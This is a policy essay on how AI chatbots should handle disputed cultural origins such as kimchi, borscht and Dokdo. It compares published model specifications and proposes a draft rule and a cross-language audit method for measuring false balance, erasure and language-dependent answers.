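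Developers could also create false balance by training models on users' approval. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, only 4% of balanced answers got very low scores, compared with 14% of one-sided answers, but the people who disliked the balanced answers complained more often of false balance. Stray and colleagues chose issues about values, and they suggest that seeking approval from both sides would also encourage accuracy on factual issues, because each side would object to the other's falsehoods. That may not work for kimchi, because if many Chinese users dislike the answer "Korea", the answer with the most equal approval could be the falsely balanced one that kimchi belongs to both countries.

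Pressure from users may be less of a problem than expected. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), three models answered users who were sceptical about science, and none moved towards false balance. The Llama model used almost three times as much language asserting a scientific consensus as it did without the scepticism. But scientific bodies publish clear statements of consensus on many subjects, and similar statements rarely exist for the history of a dish, so models may hold their position less firmly there.

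False balance is also hard to detect automatically. In *Same question, different history*, two language models coded the answers. They agreed 97% of the time on whether an answer was an erasure, but only 79% of the time when they also had to distinguish answers that favoured one claimant from answers that treated the matter as open. Nearly all of the extra disagreement was over this distinction, which is the one that matters for false balance.

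### When does caution become evasion?

A model can name every claimant and add a caveat to each without answering the question. *Clash of Languages* (2026) rates hedging from 1 to 5, and a 5 means an answer hedges so much that a clear position is difficult to find. "Kimchi has a rich and complex history that many cultures cherish" would be a good example of a 5.

A low hedging score isn't a good goal either. The scale counts opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty and caveats as hedging, so the better answer about borscht would score higher than "Borscht is a traditional Russian soup". An answer should make a definite claim wherever the evidence allows one. A simple check is to delete the caveats and see what is left. The borscht answer would still place the beetroot soup in Ukraine, but nothing would remain of the sentence about kimchi's rich history.

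This check doesn't help when the evidence doesn't settle the question, as with where people first made hummus. An evasive model and an honest one may then give similar answers. Developers also have a motive to blur the difference, because a company that sells to both Korean and Chinese customers might prefer to treat a settled question as open. It helps to require the model to explain why a question is open. A historian can check the explanation "No written recipe is early enough to show where people first made it," which is much more informative than "Historians disagree." However, a model can still make up a reason, and most users won't check it.

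Refusing to take sides on values isn't fully neutral. The Parthenon sculptures stay in London unless someone decides to return them, so people who want them returned may hear "there are arguments on both sides" as support for the British Museum. A model can reduce this problem by giving the strongest case for either side to anyone who asks. But it can't remove the problem without taking a position, and then it would be using its reach to influence a decision that belongs to Greece and Britain.

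### Users who want one line

Many people don't want four sentences about soup. They may be settling an argument at dinner or listening to a voice assistant. If the first sentence contains the main finding, the model can usually stop there:

| Question | One-line answer |
|---|---|
| Where does kimchi come from? | Korea. |
| Where does borscht come from? | The beetroot soup probably comes from what is now Ukraine. |
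| Is Dano a Chinese festival? | No, it is a Korean festival on a date that people in China celebrated first. |
| Who owns the Parthenon sculptures? | The British Museum holds them and claims ownership, which Greece rejects. |

"Korea" is technically an erasure, but it is a fair answer when the user has asked for one word, because the evidence supports it and the user can ask for more. "Ukraine" alone would be a little too confident for borscht, so that answer needs a few more words.

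The approach doesn't work when a user demands one word and no single word would be honest. If someone asks for a yes or no on whether the sculptures belong to Greece, the model should decline the format and give the one-line answer instead. Current models may not do this on their own. In *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026), models told to answer yes or no gave a balanced reply at most 11% of the time, and in most conditions they never did. They resisted more often on abortion and LGBT rights, which the paper takes as a sign that developers can train models to avoid a direct yes or no on particular subjects. If that is right, developers could do the same for disputed ownership, although users who asked for one word may find the longer reply annoying.

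### Does the word "disputed" concede something?

Seo Kyung-duk, a professor who campaigns against errors about Korean culture, objects even to answers that mention both sides. Most foreign AI systems, including ChatGPT, describe Dokdo as a disputed area, and Seo told Shin that he has repeatedly protested this. His complaint matches the South Korean government's position that Dokdo is Korean and that no territorial dispute exists. Japan first proposed taking the matter to the International Court of Justice in 1954, and South Korea refused. Accepting that there is a dispute would make it harder to keep refusing, so South Korea has a practical reason to deny one.

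Calling the islets "disputed" means that people disagree about who owns them, and doesn't imply that either side is right. Japan claims them and South Korea rejects the claim, so they are disputed in the ordinary sense of the word. An international court similarly defined a dispute in 1924 as "a disagreement on a point of law or fact". If a government could end a dispute by denying that it exists, every government in control of a contested territory would do so. Japan, for example, says that there is no territorial dispute over the Senkaku Islands, which it controls and China claims. A model that accepted Seo's argument about Dokdo would also have to accept Japan's argument about the Senkakus.

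But the reply doesn't fully answer Seo. In everyday speech, "disputed" often suggests that the evidence is balanced, as in "a disputed goal" or "a disputed election result." Using the word also lets a claimant change how others describe something just by objecting. If enough people online claimed that pizza was French, calling it "a dish of disputed origin" would be technically true but very misleading.

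A model can apply Chalmers's test of banning the word by replacing "Dokdo is disputed" with "South Korea controls the islets, and Japan also claims them." The reader then learns who controls the islets and who objects, and neither government could call the sentence false. "Kimchi is Korean, though some people in China claim it" is better than "Kimchi is of disputed origin" because it still acknowledges the disagreement but doesn't suggest that the two claims are equally strong.

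Seo might still object that any mention of Japan's claim gives it publicity, and that is true however the mention is worded. For territory, mentioning the claim still seems justified, because a reader who doesn't know that Japan claims Dokdo will misunderstand a lot of news about South Korea and Japan. The case for mentioning a rival claim is weaker for food, since someone who wants to know what to serve with kimchi loses nothing if the model never mentions China.

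## What rule should a developer write, and may answers vary by country?

Models are unlikely to answer this way reliably unless a developer writes down what it wants and trains for it. Several developers publish a specification, a document that describes how their models should behave. The specification guides training, and publishing it also helps outsiders tell whether a bad answer is a mistake or a policy, a benefit OpenAI mentions in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). For example, if a developer has promised that facts won't vary by language, but its chatbot gives kimchi one origin in Korean and another in Chinese, anyone who reads both languages can point to the broken promise.

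The best-known specifications contain general rules on neutrality, but none appears to address heritage disputes specifically. OpenAI has also published a position on national versions of its products.

### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) includes the principle "Assume an objective point of view". Under it, models should rely on evidence from reliable sources for factual questions. On moral questions, they should generally give context without taking a stance, except on fundamental violations of human rights such as slavery. When a topic has several perspectives, they should present the strongest arguments for each and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support".

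That last phrase is a problem for contested origin questions, because acceptance and evidence can conflict. Hundreds of millions of people may believe a claim about a festival because they learned it at school, even if the evidence for it is poor. OpenAI doesn't specify there which should count for more, or whose acceptance matters. A model that weighted acceptance heavily would favour claimants from populous countries.

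The examples under this principle cover dog adoption, taxes and affirmative action, among other subjects, but no disputed food, festival or artifact, so they don't settle the matter. The most useful example for heritage comes under a neighbouring principle, that no topic is off limits. OpenAI says a model asked for the story of Tiananmen Square should describe the 1989 protests and massacre, and it counts an answer that covers only the square's cultural and historical significance as a violation. By the same reasoning, a model asked who owns the Parthenon sculptures evades the question if it replies with a paragraph on their beauty.

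OpenAI has since revised the document. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which is relevant to loaded questions such as why Korea "stole" the Dragon Boat Festival. The newest version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that this version reorganises the guidance around five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

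In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the two texts similar in philosophy and practice, and reports that the "red-line principles", OpenAI's most basic public commitments, are unchanged. In the 2025 version, these included a promise that localization would never override principles such as objectivity in OpenAI's own consumer products, except to comply with the law.

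Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new default on following relevant social norms, which could work against that promise. A polite guest in Kyiv praises the borscht without bringing up Russia's claim to it. If a model treated this courtesy as a relevant norm, it might omit Russia's claim when talking to Ukrainians. OpenAI lists honesty as a separate value, so it probably doesn't intend this, but an example would make that clear.

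### What OpenAI promises about national versions

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) lets a national version of ChatGPT sound different and use another language, but rules out any change to "the substance or balance of facts". OpenAI promises that if a law requires ChatGPT to omit something, ChatGPT will tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it. OpenAI also promises to mark anything it adds.

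This is the closest any of these documents comes to a rule against giving different answers, as DeepSeek does on kimchi. The word "balance" also rules out slanted emphasis, such as an answer in Russian that describes Russian borscht for a paragraph and mentions Ukraine in passing.

But the promise covers only products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI encourages companies that build on its models and administrators of ChatGPT subscriptions for organisations to follow the same principles, but doesn't require them to. OpenAI's main example of localization is a pilot for students in Estonia, which uses the education version of ChatGPT and incorporates local curricula. Institutions subscribe to that version, so the promise may not strictly bind its administrators.

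Companies that build on the models can also switch off the objectivity default. OpenAI calls these companies "developers", but this report uses Anthropic's term, "operators", because "developer" here means the company that trains the model. In one of OpenAI's examples, an operator tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model should comply. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction.

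However, only an explicit instruction can do this. OpenAI describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that shouldn't change because of hints about what the user might like. Writing in Korean is at most a hint about the user, so under this rule it shouldn't change whom the model credits with kimchi.

### Anthropic, Google and Wikipedia

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on both sides of a deep disagreement. Claude should therefore offer balanced information on contested questions and use neutral terms. Anthropic also warns against false balance. Claude should be reticent mainly on questions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. When the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so plainly.

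That distinction works better for heritage than OpenAI's phrase about acceptance and evidence. Under Anthropic's rule, Claude should say that modern kimchi developed in Korea and that nobody knows where people first made lavash, and stay neutral on who should have the Parthenon sculptures. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic emphasises character and virtue, while OpenAI emphasises rules of action. Outsiders can more easily check whether a model followed a rule, but a model with good judgement may cope better with an unforeseen dispute.

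Google's public overview of its Gemini app is less detailed. Under it, Gemini should offer several viewpoints when authoritative sources can't settle a question, unless the user asks for a particular one. This rule leaves open what counts as an authoritative source. South Korea's and Japan's foreign ministries are both official sources on Dokdo, and they contradict each other.

Wikipedia's neutrality policy dates from the encyclopedia's first years, long before any of these documents. Editors must represent all significant views published in reliable sources, fairly and in proportion to each view's prominence in those sources. A view's popularity among editors or the general public doesn't affect how much space it gets. In principle, this solves the problem of acceptance, because a claim that many people repeat online but few historians support gets little space. The policy doesn't appear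 to mention heritage disputes by name either, although Wikipedia's editors have argued about many of them.

Wikipedia is a much weaker precedent for consistency across languages. Each language edition has its own editors, who mostly use sources in their own language, and the policy doesn't require the Korean and Chinese articles on the same dish to agree. Readers can at least compare the editions, but chatbot users can't see each other's answers, so a developer that borrows Wikipedia's rule also needs a rule about consistency across languages.

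### Why some people want national versions

The simplest argument for letting answers vary by country is relevance. A Korean child who asks about Dano probably wants to hear about wrestling, swings and washing hair in water boiled with sweet flag, and may have little interest in a comparison with Chinese dragon boats. Few people would object to adapting an answer in this way.

A stronger argument is that a single worldwide answer isn't neutral. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, decide the answer, and they rely on whatever evidence is easiest to find. Peoples that kept few written records, or lost them through conquest, are at a disadvantage. Ukrainians are at war with a country that claims their national dish, and they may feel that an American company writing an even-handed paragraph about it is one more outsider deciding what is theirs.

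Governments have responded by seeking "sovereign AI", meaning the ability to develop and control AI with a country's own infrastructure, data and staff. OpenAI says governments have told it that they want to build such systems with the company, not just get translations. South Korea has promised a free homegrown chatbot, partly to reduce reliance on foreign platforms, according to CNA's *South Korea promises free homegrown AI chatbot this year* (2026).

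It is unclear what these projects would do about culture. 이 (2026) observes in the Korean opinion column *소버린 AI의 빈칸, 문화* (roughly, "Culture, the blank in sovereign AI") that governments often justify sovereign AI by appealing to national language and culture. For example, a consortium led by SK Telecom presented a 519-billion-parameter model and aims to reflect Korean culture deeply. But the public debate is mostly about computing power and budgets. It is also unsettled who decides what counts as Korean culture and how anyone would check that a model reflects it. The government's tests of Korean models appear to focus on skills such as spelling and dialect.

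이 also mentions a study of nine Asian languages in which Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, adapted to Korean cultural contexts better than the other multilingual models. A model's country of origin is therefore a poor guide to how well it handles a culture. It may be a better guide to which country it favors, since Bladon and Bent found that post-training gave one version of Qwen a strong preference for China in conflicts between countries. A Korean government could reasonably want a model that is good on both counts, but building one in Korea would not guarantee either.

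Some differences in answers between countries result from their laws. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that damages the national image. An official could apply that prohibition to an answer about a festival, though it is unclear whether any has. In India, publishing a map that doesn't match the official survey is a crime.

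Google Maps is also an example of how a company may handle such demands. It shows Kashmir as part of India to users in India, and as disputed to users elsewhere. In 2025 it began to show "Gulf of America" to users in the United States, "Gulf of Mexico" to users in Mexico, and both names to everyone else. There is some excuse for choosing one name on a map, where a label has room for only a word or two, but a chatbot has room to give everyone both names.

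### Why the facts should stay the same

The main objection to national versions is that users would get different facts without knowing it. A Korean student and a Chinese student could each read that the other's country is stealing their festival. Textbooks and newspapers can be just as partisan, but people abroad can read and criticise them.

National versions also give a lot of power to whoever defines the nation's view, which can harm minorities within the country. Ethnic Koreans in north-eastern China make kimchi and are Chinese citizens. Tatars and Bashkirs make chak-chak and are mostly Russian citizens. A version that follows "Chinese" or "Russian" memory would probably follow the government's account, which may leave out these minorities or take credit for their food.

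To vary answers by country, a developer would have to sort users by nationality, location or language, and any choice would give some people another country's version of history.

Worldwide answers can be unfair to peoples with few records, which is a good reason to improve the shared answer. If Korean archives contain better evidence about kimchi than English websites do, readers in Brazil should get it too. A national version would give that evidence only to Koreans, who are least likely to need it.

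This reply doesn't address the concern about power, because a few companies still decide what the shared answer will be. A developer can reduce the problem by consulting historians from every claimant's country and publishing the results, but it has to make the final decision. A shared answer is still better than letting each government choose its own, because everyone can criticize it and its mistakes are easier to notice.

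### What may vary

A middle position is to let examples and emphasis vary, but not the facts, the claimants or the stated confidence.

| Part of the answer | May it vary by country or language? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and tone | Yes | An answer in Chinese explains the difference between *xinqi* and *pao cai* |
| Local examples | Yes | A Polish reader hears about the clear borscht that Poles eat on Christmas Eve |
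| Background | Yes | A reader in Brazil may need an explanation of who Lord Elgin was |
| Dates and events | No | Chilli reached Korea after 1492 in every language |
| Claimants | No | An answer in Ukrainian mentions that Russians also cook borscht |
| Stated confidence | No | "Probably developed in what is now Ukraine" doesn't become "certainly" in Kyiv or "possibly" in Moscow |

This position is weak on emphasis, because a model could name every claimant and still give four paragraphs to one and only half a sentence to the other. OpenAI's rule about the balance of facts is stricter and would forbid this. A reasonable compromise is to keep the main finding and the sentence about rival claims the same in every country, and put local details after them. A Polish reader would then learn that beetroot soup probably developed in what is now Ukraine before reading about its place in Christmas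 Eve meals.

A developer can judge whether an adaptation goes too far by imagining that two users translate their answers and swap them. Each user may find details that their own answer lacked, but should not find a contradiction or a claimant they had never heard of.

Minor differences in how confident answers sound across languages are unavoidable, because words such as "probably" don't have exact equivalents in every language, and some languages mark uncertainty with grammar. The rule should forbid only differences that a reader would notice, such as presenting a claim as settled in one language and doubtful in another.

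### A draft clause

A developer could write the middle position into its specification like this:

> When a user asks where a food, festival, artifact or tradition comes from, or whose it is, and nations disagree, give the answer the evidence supports and say how strong the evidence is. Name any rival claimant that a government, a major institution or many people put forward. If the dispute is about rights or values, give each side's best case without choosing between them. Keep the facts, the claimants and the stated confidence the same in every language and country, though examples, vocabulary and local detail may vary. If a user asks for one side's view, give it and label it. An operator may limit the subject but may not have you state a false origin or deny that a rival claim exists. If a law forbids part of the answer, tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. If the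 user wants a one-word answer, give it only when the evidence clearly favours one claimant. Otherwise, use one sentence.

The clause leaves out the steps for composing an answer, which a developer could put in its training guidelines. It also doesn't define good evidence. Wikipedia's approach of relying on what reliable sources publish is a sensible default, but the sources should come from the languages of all the claimants.

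OpenAI compares a specification to a constitution, which needs case law to deal with unforeseen situations. A clause on heritage needs examples more than most clauses do, because "clearly favours" means little without them. The examples should be difficult. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of OpenAI's latest revision is that many of the added examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. Kimchi is a fairly easy example, since the evidence settles the question. Borscht would be a more useful example, because the evidence favours Ukraine for the beetroot soup but not for every soup with that name.

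### A tourism board's chatbot

Suppose Ukraine's tourism agency builds a chatbot and instructs it to promote borscht as Ukrainian. OpenAI's 2025 rules would allow much of this because operators can override the objectivity default. Under the draft clause, the chatbot could recommend restaurants and describe regional recipes without mentioning Russia. If a tourist asked where borscht comes from, it would have to give the evidence and add that other peoples have long cooked the soup. If the tourist asked whether Russians also eat borscht, the chatbot could not deny it.

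Tourists expect promotion from a tourism board, so one-sidedness is less deceptive here than in a general chatbot. But expecting enthusiasm doesn't mean expecting false history, and the extra half sentence is only a small burden on the board.

OpenAI gives a different reason for allowing operators broad freedom. It trusts that operators who impose overly restrictive rules on their users will be less competitive. Competition may work when users can see the restriction, but it is unlikely to correct a falsehood about soup, because a tourist who reads it stated confidently has no reason to switch to another chatbot.

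### A school tool that follows a national curriculum

A curriculum can set which subjects students learn, in what order and in how much depth, and a school tool should follow it on these points. Contested claims in the curriculum are harder to handle. In an exam, a Korean student may have to write that Goguryeo was a Korean kingdom, and a Chinese student that it was a regional regime within China.

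The tool can tell either student which answer the textbook gives and the examiner expects, and add that historians in other countries may disagree. Attributing the answer to the textbook keeps the tool's statement true and still helps the student pass. For young children, one simple sentence is enough, such as "People in China and Korea both care about this kingdom's history."

Some education ministries may reject a tool that contradicts the textbook even this gently. The developer must then either break its rule or lose the contract. Losing the contract seems right if the ministry wants the tool to present a false claim as fact, but the students may then get a more partisan tool from another developer. Refusing protects the reliability of the developer's own product more than it protects those students.

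### A user who asks for one country's view

The clause allows a user to ask for Greece's case for the return of the Parthenon sculptures, and the model should make that case well. OpenAI has a similar principle that models should generally present views from any point on a spectrum of opinion when asked. Refusing would be unhelpful to students, lawyers and journalists, who often need the case for one side.

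The label matters because people copy answers and post them without the question. "Greece argues that the sculptures belong together" remains accurate in a screenshot, but without "Greece argues that", the claim reads as the model's own opinion. Fiction needs an exception. If a novelist wants a patriotic grandmother to claim that her people invented baklava, her speech doesn't need a label.

Standing instructions are harder to handle because a user might set a preference such as "always answer from China's point of view" and forget about it months later. OpenAI would treat this as an explicit instruction, which makes the shift in viewpoint legitimate. Under the draft clause, the model would still comply but add a short label to every answer the preference affects, which some users would find tiresome. The clause also wouldn't let the model invent evidence for China's side, because a government's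 point of view doesn't include sources that nobody has found.

### A law that forbids an answer

Laws about where a soup comes from are probably rare, but laws on borders, national symbols and the conduct of past wars can affect answers about artifacts and ancient kingdoms. The draft clause follows OpenAI's approach, in which the model leaves out what the law forbids and tells the user it has done so.

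This fails if the law also forbids the notice, because the user then can't learn that the answer is incomplete. It also fails if the law requires a particular statement, such as that a festival belongs to one nation. A model can obey that requirement honestly by attributing the statement, as in "Under this country's law, the festival is national heritage." If the law requires the model to assert a falsehood in its own voice, the developer should have the model decline the subject. If declining is also illegal, the developer's only honest options are to challenge the law or withdraw the product.

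The developer should also apply such a law only to users in that country, not to everyone who writes in its language. Otherwise a Russian law would determine what Russian speakers in Kazakhstan, Israel and Germany can read. That would be a serious side effect, because they can't vote in Russian elections.

### A one-word format

The draft clause allows "Korea" alone for kimchi, but not "Ukraine" alone for borscht. The kimchi rule resembles OpenAI's 2025 Spec, which accepts a plain "Yes" when a user demands only "Yes" or "No" on a moral question that OpenAI regards as clear.

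A quiz app may ask a model to fill in a field called "country" for 10,000 dishes, and a sentence in that field could make the program fail. The model could enter several countries if the format allows it, or leave the field empty and report the problem elsewhere. If neither is possible, the best solution is for the operator to change the format. BORSCH, the collection of post-Soviet dishes, already allows several countries of origin for each dish, so asking for this change is practical. But a model that receives one field at a time may have no way to ask, and the clause doesn't solve that.

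### Do written instructions work?

A developer can add a written rule to the model's instructions at the start of each conversation, or train the model to follow it. Adding the rule to the instructions is easy, but some evidence suggests that vague instructions of this kind achieve little.

Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, tested four models on 109 historical events, each involving two of the following: the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and China. For each event, a model read a neutral description and one view from each country. It then chose which view was correct, or answered that both were wrong or both equally correct. The researchers repeated the test with the added sentence "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased and free from reliance on stereotypes". They also tried telling the model that it was a Chinese patriot and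 should answer from China's perspective.

These are the results for disputes between the United States and China:

| Model | Chose the US view | Chose the US view when told to be unbiased | Chose the Chinese view | Chose the Chinese view when told to be a patriot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 81% | 83% | 19% | 95% |
| GigaChat Max (Russia) | 71% | 67% | 14% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 31% | 36% | 21% | 93% |
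| Llama 4 Maverick | 29% | 24% | 24% | 93% |

Asking the models to be unbiased changed the share of answers favouring the United States by five percentage points or less, raising it in some cases and lowering it in others. Each model gave only 42 answers (three for each of 14 events), so these changes amount to one or two answers. The patriot instruction changed nearly all the answers. Adding the request to be unbiased to the patriot instruction hardly helped, and the models still chose the Chinese view at least 86% of the time.

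Salnikov and colleagues count any consistent preference as a bias, but for some events one side's account may simply be more accurate. We therefore don't know how much the instruction should change a model's answers. If GPT-4o mini favoured the United States partly because the American account was sometimes better, an effective instruction shouldn't have reduced its score to 50%. Still, its score barely changed, which makes it hard to believe that the instruction had much effect on how the model compared the accounts.

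The most likely explanation for the contrast is that "answer from the Chinese perspective" specifies what to write, while "unbiased" gives a model nothing to correct if it already treats its answer as fair. If this is right, a clause that requires the model to name particular kinds of claimants, and to keep them the same in every language, should work better than a general appeal to fairness. But following an instruction to answer as a patriot is also easier than balancing evidence, so the success of that instruction doesn't show that a detailed clause on heritage would work.

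Stating which country held each view affected answers more than asking for fairness did. When Salnikov and colleagues added this information to the prompt, GigaChat's choice of the US view fell from 71% to 14%, and it called the two views equally correct 62% of the time, up from 14%. That may be false balance rather than an improvement. In disputes between the United Kingdom and the United States, the same change raised GPT-4o mini's choice of the US view from 76% to 91%. The draft clause also has the model name the claimants, so a developer would have to check it for similar side effects.

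Bladon and Bent instructed models to be neutral, and Li and colleagues gave models a peacekeeper persona, with partial or mixed effects. All these tests concern wars and territory. Salnikov and colleagues also used models that were small or are now dated, and newer models generally follow detailed instructions better. Nobody has tested the draft clause, so we have little basis for predicting how much it would change answers about food.

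Training the model to follow the rule is more promising, but a rule in a specification doesn't guarantee the behaviour. OpenAI describes its Spec as a target, usually zero to three months ahead of what its models do. It says training may lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach something that conflicts with it. It adds that a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

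Learning the examples instead of the rule is a particular risk for heritage questions. If a developer trains a model on twenty good answers about kimchi, the model may learn only that kimchi is Korean, and it could still tell Russian users that borscht is Russian. It would be better to train on many disputes, in all the claimants' languages, and include some where the evidence favours the less famous side. The developer should also keep some disputes out of training to test whether the model has learned the rule.

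## How can the behaviour be audited?

A written rule helps outsiders only if they can check whether a model follows it. A small team can collect a model's answers in a day or two. Choosing the questions fairly and judging the answers take much longer, and most of the possible mistakes are in those two steps.

### Choosing the disputes

An audit team should write down its rule for selecting questions before asking a model anything, because a team that tries questions out first will tend to keep the ones with embarrassing answers. *Same question, different history* included a dispute only if it had a clear "who invented it" question, main claimants from at least two nations, and a peer-reviewed source documenting the competing claims. The researchers fixed this rule in advance but didn't register it publicly, so readers have to take their word for the timing. Posting a dated copy online would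 have solved this for free.

A heritage audit should include a dispute if a government, a major institution or many people support each claim, and if there is enough published evidence to assess it. This rule is better than requiring a peer-reviewed source, which would exclude many disputes over food because scholars have written little about them. Auditors could build a long list from news searches in several languages and draw from it at random, limiting how many disputes involve the same two nations. The final list should include some disputes in which the evidence favours the less famous claimant, because otherwise a model that always names the more famous one would look accurate.

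The team also has to assign each claimant a language before it sees any results. Guey and colleagues chose the language of the nation where people mainly make the claim, so Nikola Tesla counts as an English-language claimant to the radio despite his Serbian origin. This measure doesn't work for heritage disputes in which the claimants share a language. Lebanese and Palestinians both claim hummus and speak Arabic, so changing the language can't show which of them a model favours.

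An audit also needs control items whose national origin nobody disputes, such as mole poblano or China's Terracotta Army, to provide a baseline for ordinary errors and language effects. The controls should be about as obscure as the disputed items, because if they are so easy that the model always names the right country, they can't reveal those errors or effects.

### Writing the reference notes

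For each item, the team writes a note of about a page on what the evidence supports under each meaning of "origin", how strong that evidence is, who makes which claim, and what nobody knows. For kimchi, the team would write that the modern dish developed in Korea, that the oldest surviving texts about pickled vegetables are Chinese, and that nobody knows who first pickled vegetables.

A historian from each claimant's country and one from neither should check the note. They should work separately at first so that nobody defers to a senior colleague. If they still disagree about a fact after comparing sources, the team can mark it as open and accept either answer. The team should then freeze the notes before collecting any answers. Skipping these checks can ruin a test, as with the food benchmark whose answer key listed a Georgian cheese bread as Sudanese.

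Experts from each side aren't always available. A historian at a state university in Russia or China may not feel free to contradict the government, although anonymous review would help. A small people such as the Gagauz of Moldova may have no specialist in the history of its food. A local cook could check how people make a dish today but probably not how old it is.

### Asking the questions

Each item needs an open question, such as "Where does borscht come from?", and a question that names two claimants. Auditors should ask the second question with the names in both orders, because models may favour the name that comes first. Guey and colleagues turned their templates into 1,380 prompts, checked the grammar of each and did not change them during the study.

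Translations of heritage questions should be checked for meaning as well as grammar. One person should translate each question, and another should translate it back without seeing the original. Native speakers from the claimants' countries can then compare the versions. If a language has two words for the disputed item, as Chinese has *pao cai* and *xinqi* for kimchi, the team should ask the question with each word and report the results separately.

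When an audit compares answers across languages, having too few matched translations can make it impossible to tell whether a large difference is due to chance. In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) asked four models to recommend estate agents, car dealers and insurance brokers in European cities. Only nine of the English prompts had an exact translation into the local language. On those nine pairs, the models named a person in 36.7% of answers in English and 15.6% in the local language, but this difference could still be due to chance (p = 0.074).

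To test for the effect of nationality, the team adds "I'm a student from Ukraine", "I'm a student from Russia" or the neutral "I'm a student" before the question, and changes nothing else. A plan for one model might look like this:

| Part of the audit | Calculation | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed items | 50 disputes × 4 languages × 3 questions × 2 repeats | 1,200 |
| Control items | 15 items × 4 languages × 3 questions × 2 repeats | 360 |
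| Stated nationality | 50 disputes × 3 personas × 2 repeats, in English | 300 |
| Question language against answer language | 50 disputes × 4 combinations × 2 repeats | 400 |

Auditors ask each question in four languages: the two associated with the competing claims, English, and one whose speakers have no stake in the dispute. They should start a new conversation each time, because some models keep answering in the language they began with.

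Technical faults can change the results without anyone noticing. When Guey and colleagues first ran GLM-5.1, it used up its output limit on internal reasoning and completed only about 23% of its answers, so they switched the reasoning off and ran it again. Żatuchin was studying models that search the web but sent 600 questions to an OpenAI model through an interface that couldn't search, and had to collect those answers again. Reading a few dozen raw answers before the full run would catch most faults of this kind.

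The team should also record the date, the settings and the exact model version. Testing a model through the developer's programming interface is convenient, but the app that most people use may add hidden instructions, web search and memory, so the results may not apply to the app.

### Separating the question's language from the answer's

Models in the inventions study nearly always answered in the language of the question. A test that varies the question language and the answer language separately is still missing. For kimchi, the audit team would ask in Korean and in Chinese, and request answers in both languages for each. Every prompt has to specify the answer language, even when it matches the question language, because otherwise the matched and mixed prompts would also differ in whether they contain that instruction.

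With invented numbers, the share of answers that name Korea might be:

| | Answer in Korean | Answer in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Question in Korean | 90% | 70% |
| Question in Chinese | 80% | 60% |

In this example, changing the question from Chinese to Korean adds 10 points and changing the answer from Chinese to Korean adds 20, whichever language the other is in. Because the answer's language has the larger effect, the model probably has the information when asked in Chinese but tends to leave it out when writing in Chinese. In real results, the effect of the question's language may depend on the answer's language.

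In a simpler version, the team asks the questions in every language and requests all the answers in English. The answers are easier to code because every name is in the same script, but this version measures only the effect of the question's language. Some models will still answer in other languages, so the team should report how often that happens.

### What to measure

Four measures cover most of what a user would care about:

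erasure rate = answers that present one claimant as settled fact and name no rival ÷ all usable answers

in-language advantage = percentage of answers naming the claimant in its associated language − percentage naming it in the other languages

nationality shift = (pairs of answers that lean towards the user's country − pairs that lean away) ÷ all pairs

factual accuracy = answers that give the main finding in the notes and contradict nothing in them ÷ all usable answers

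The team should count refusals and answers that stop midway separately from usable answers. If the place where people first made lavash is unknown according to the notes, an answer that confidently names Armenia counts as inaccurate. For the nationality shift, each pair contains the answers given to users from the two opposing countries. The coder must not know which user got which answer.

Consistency isn't enough on its own. Three imaginary models could answer the kimchi question like this:

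| Model | Asked in Korean | Asked in Chinese | Asked in English | Korea's in-language advantage | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Korea | Korea | Korea | 0 | 100% |
| B | China | China | China | 0 | 0% |
| C | Korea | China | Korea | +50 | 67% |

Model B is perfectly consistent and always wrong. If an audit reported only the in-language advantage, B would look as good as A and better than C, even though C is right most of the time. A developer could improve C's score by training it to give the Chinese answer everywhere.

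The erasure rate can be misleading too. A model can avoid every erasure by listing all the claimants as equals, which would be false balance for kimchi. The team should report erasure separately for disputes that the evidence settles and for those it doesn't.

### Coding the answers

Reading thousands of answers in a dozen languages is too much for a small team, so researchers usually have another language model code them. Guey and colleagues used a three-level scheme:

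- 0, erasure: one claimant as settled fact, with no rival and no sign of a dispute;
- 1, partial: a main claimant, plus a rival or a remark that some people give the credit to someone else;
- 2, contested: the credit is open.

The coding rules also cover awkward cases. "There is no single inventor" gets a 2. An answer that hedges but names only one claimant, such as "It was probably Marconi", gets a 0. The coder separately lists the claimants each answer names, whatever script the names are written in.

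These codes describe what an answer does, not whether it is accurate. An evasive reply about kimchi's many origins would get a 2 and the correct answer might get a 1, so the team still has to score accuracy against the notes.

Two models from different developers, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, did the coding. The published codes never come from the model that wrote the answer, since models tend to favour their own writing. The two coders agreed this often:

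| Decision | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer names a given claimant | 98.4% | 0.95 |
| Whether the answer is an erasure | 97.0% | 0.60 |
| Which of the three levels applies | 79.1% | 0.61 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

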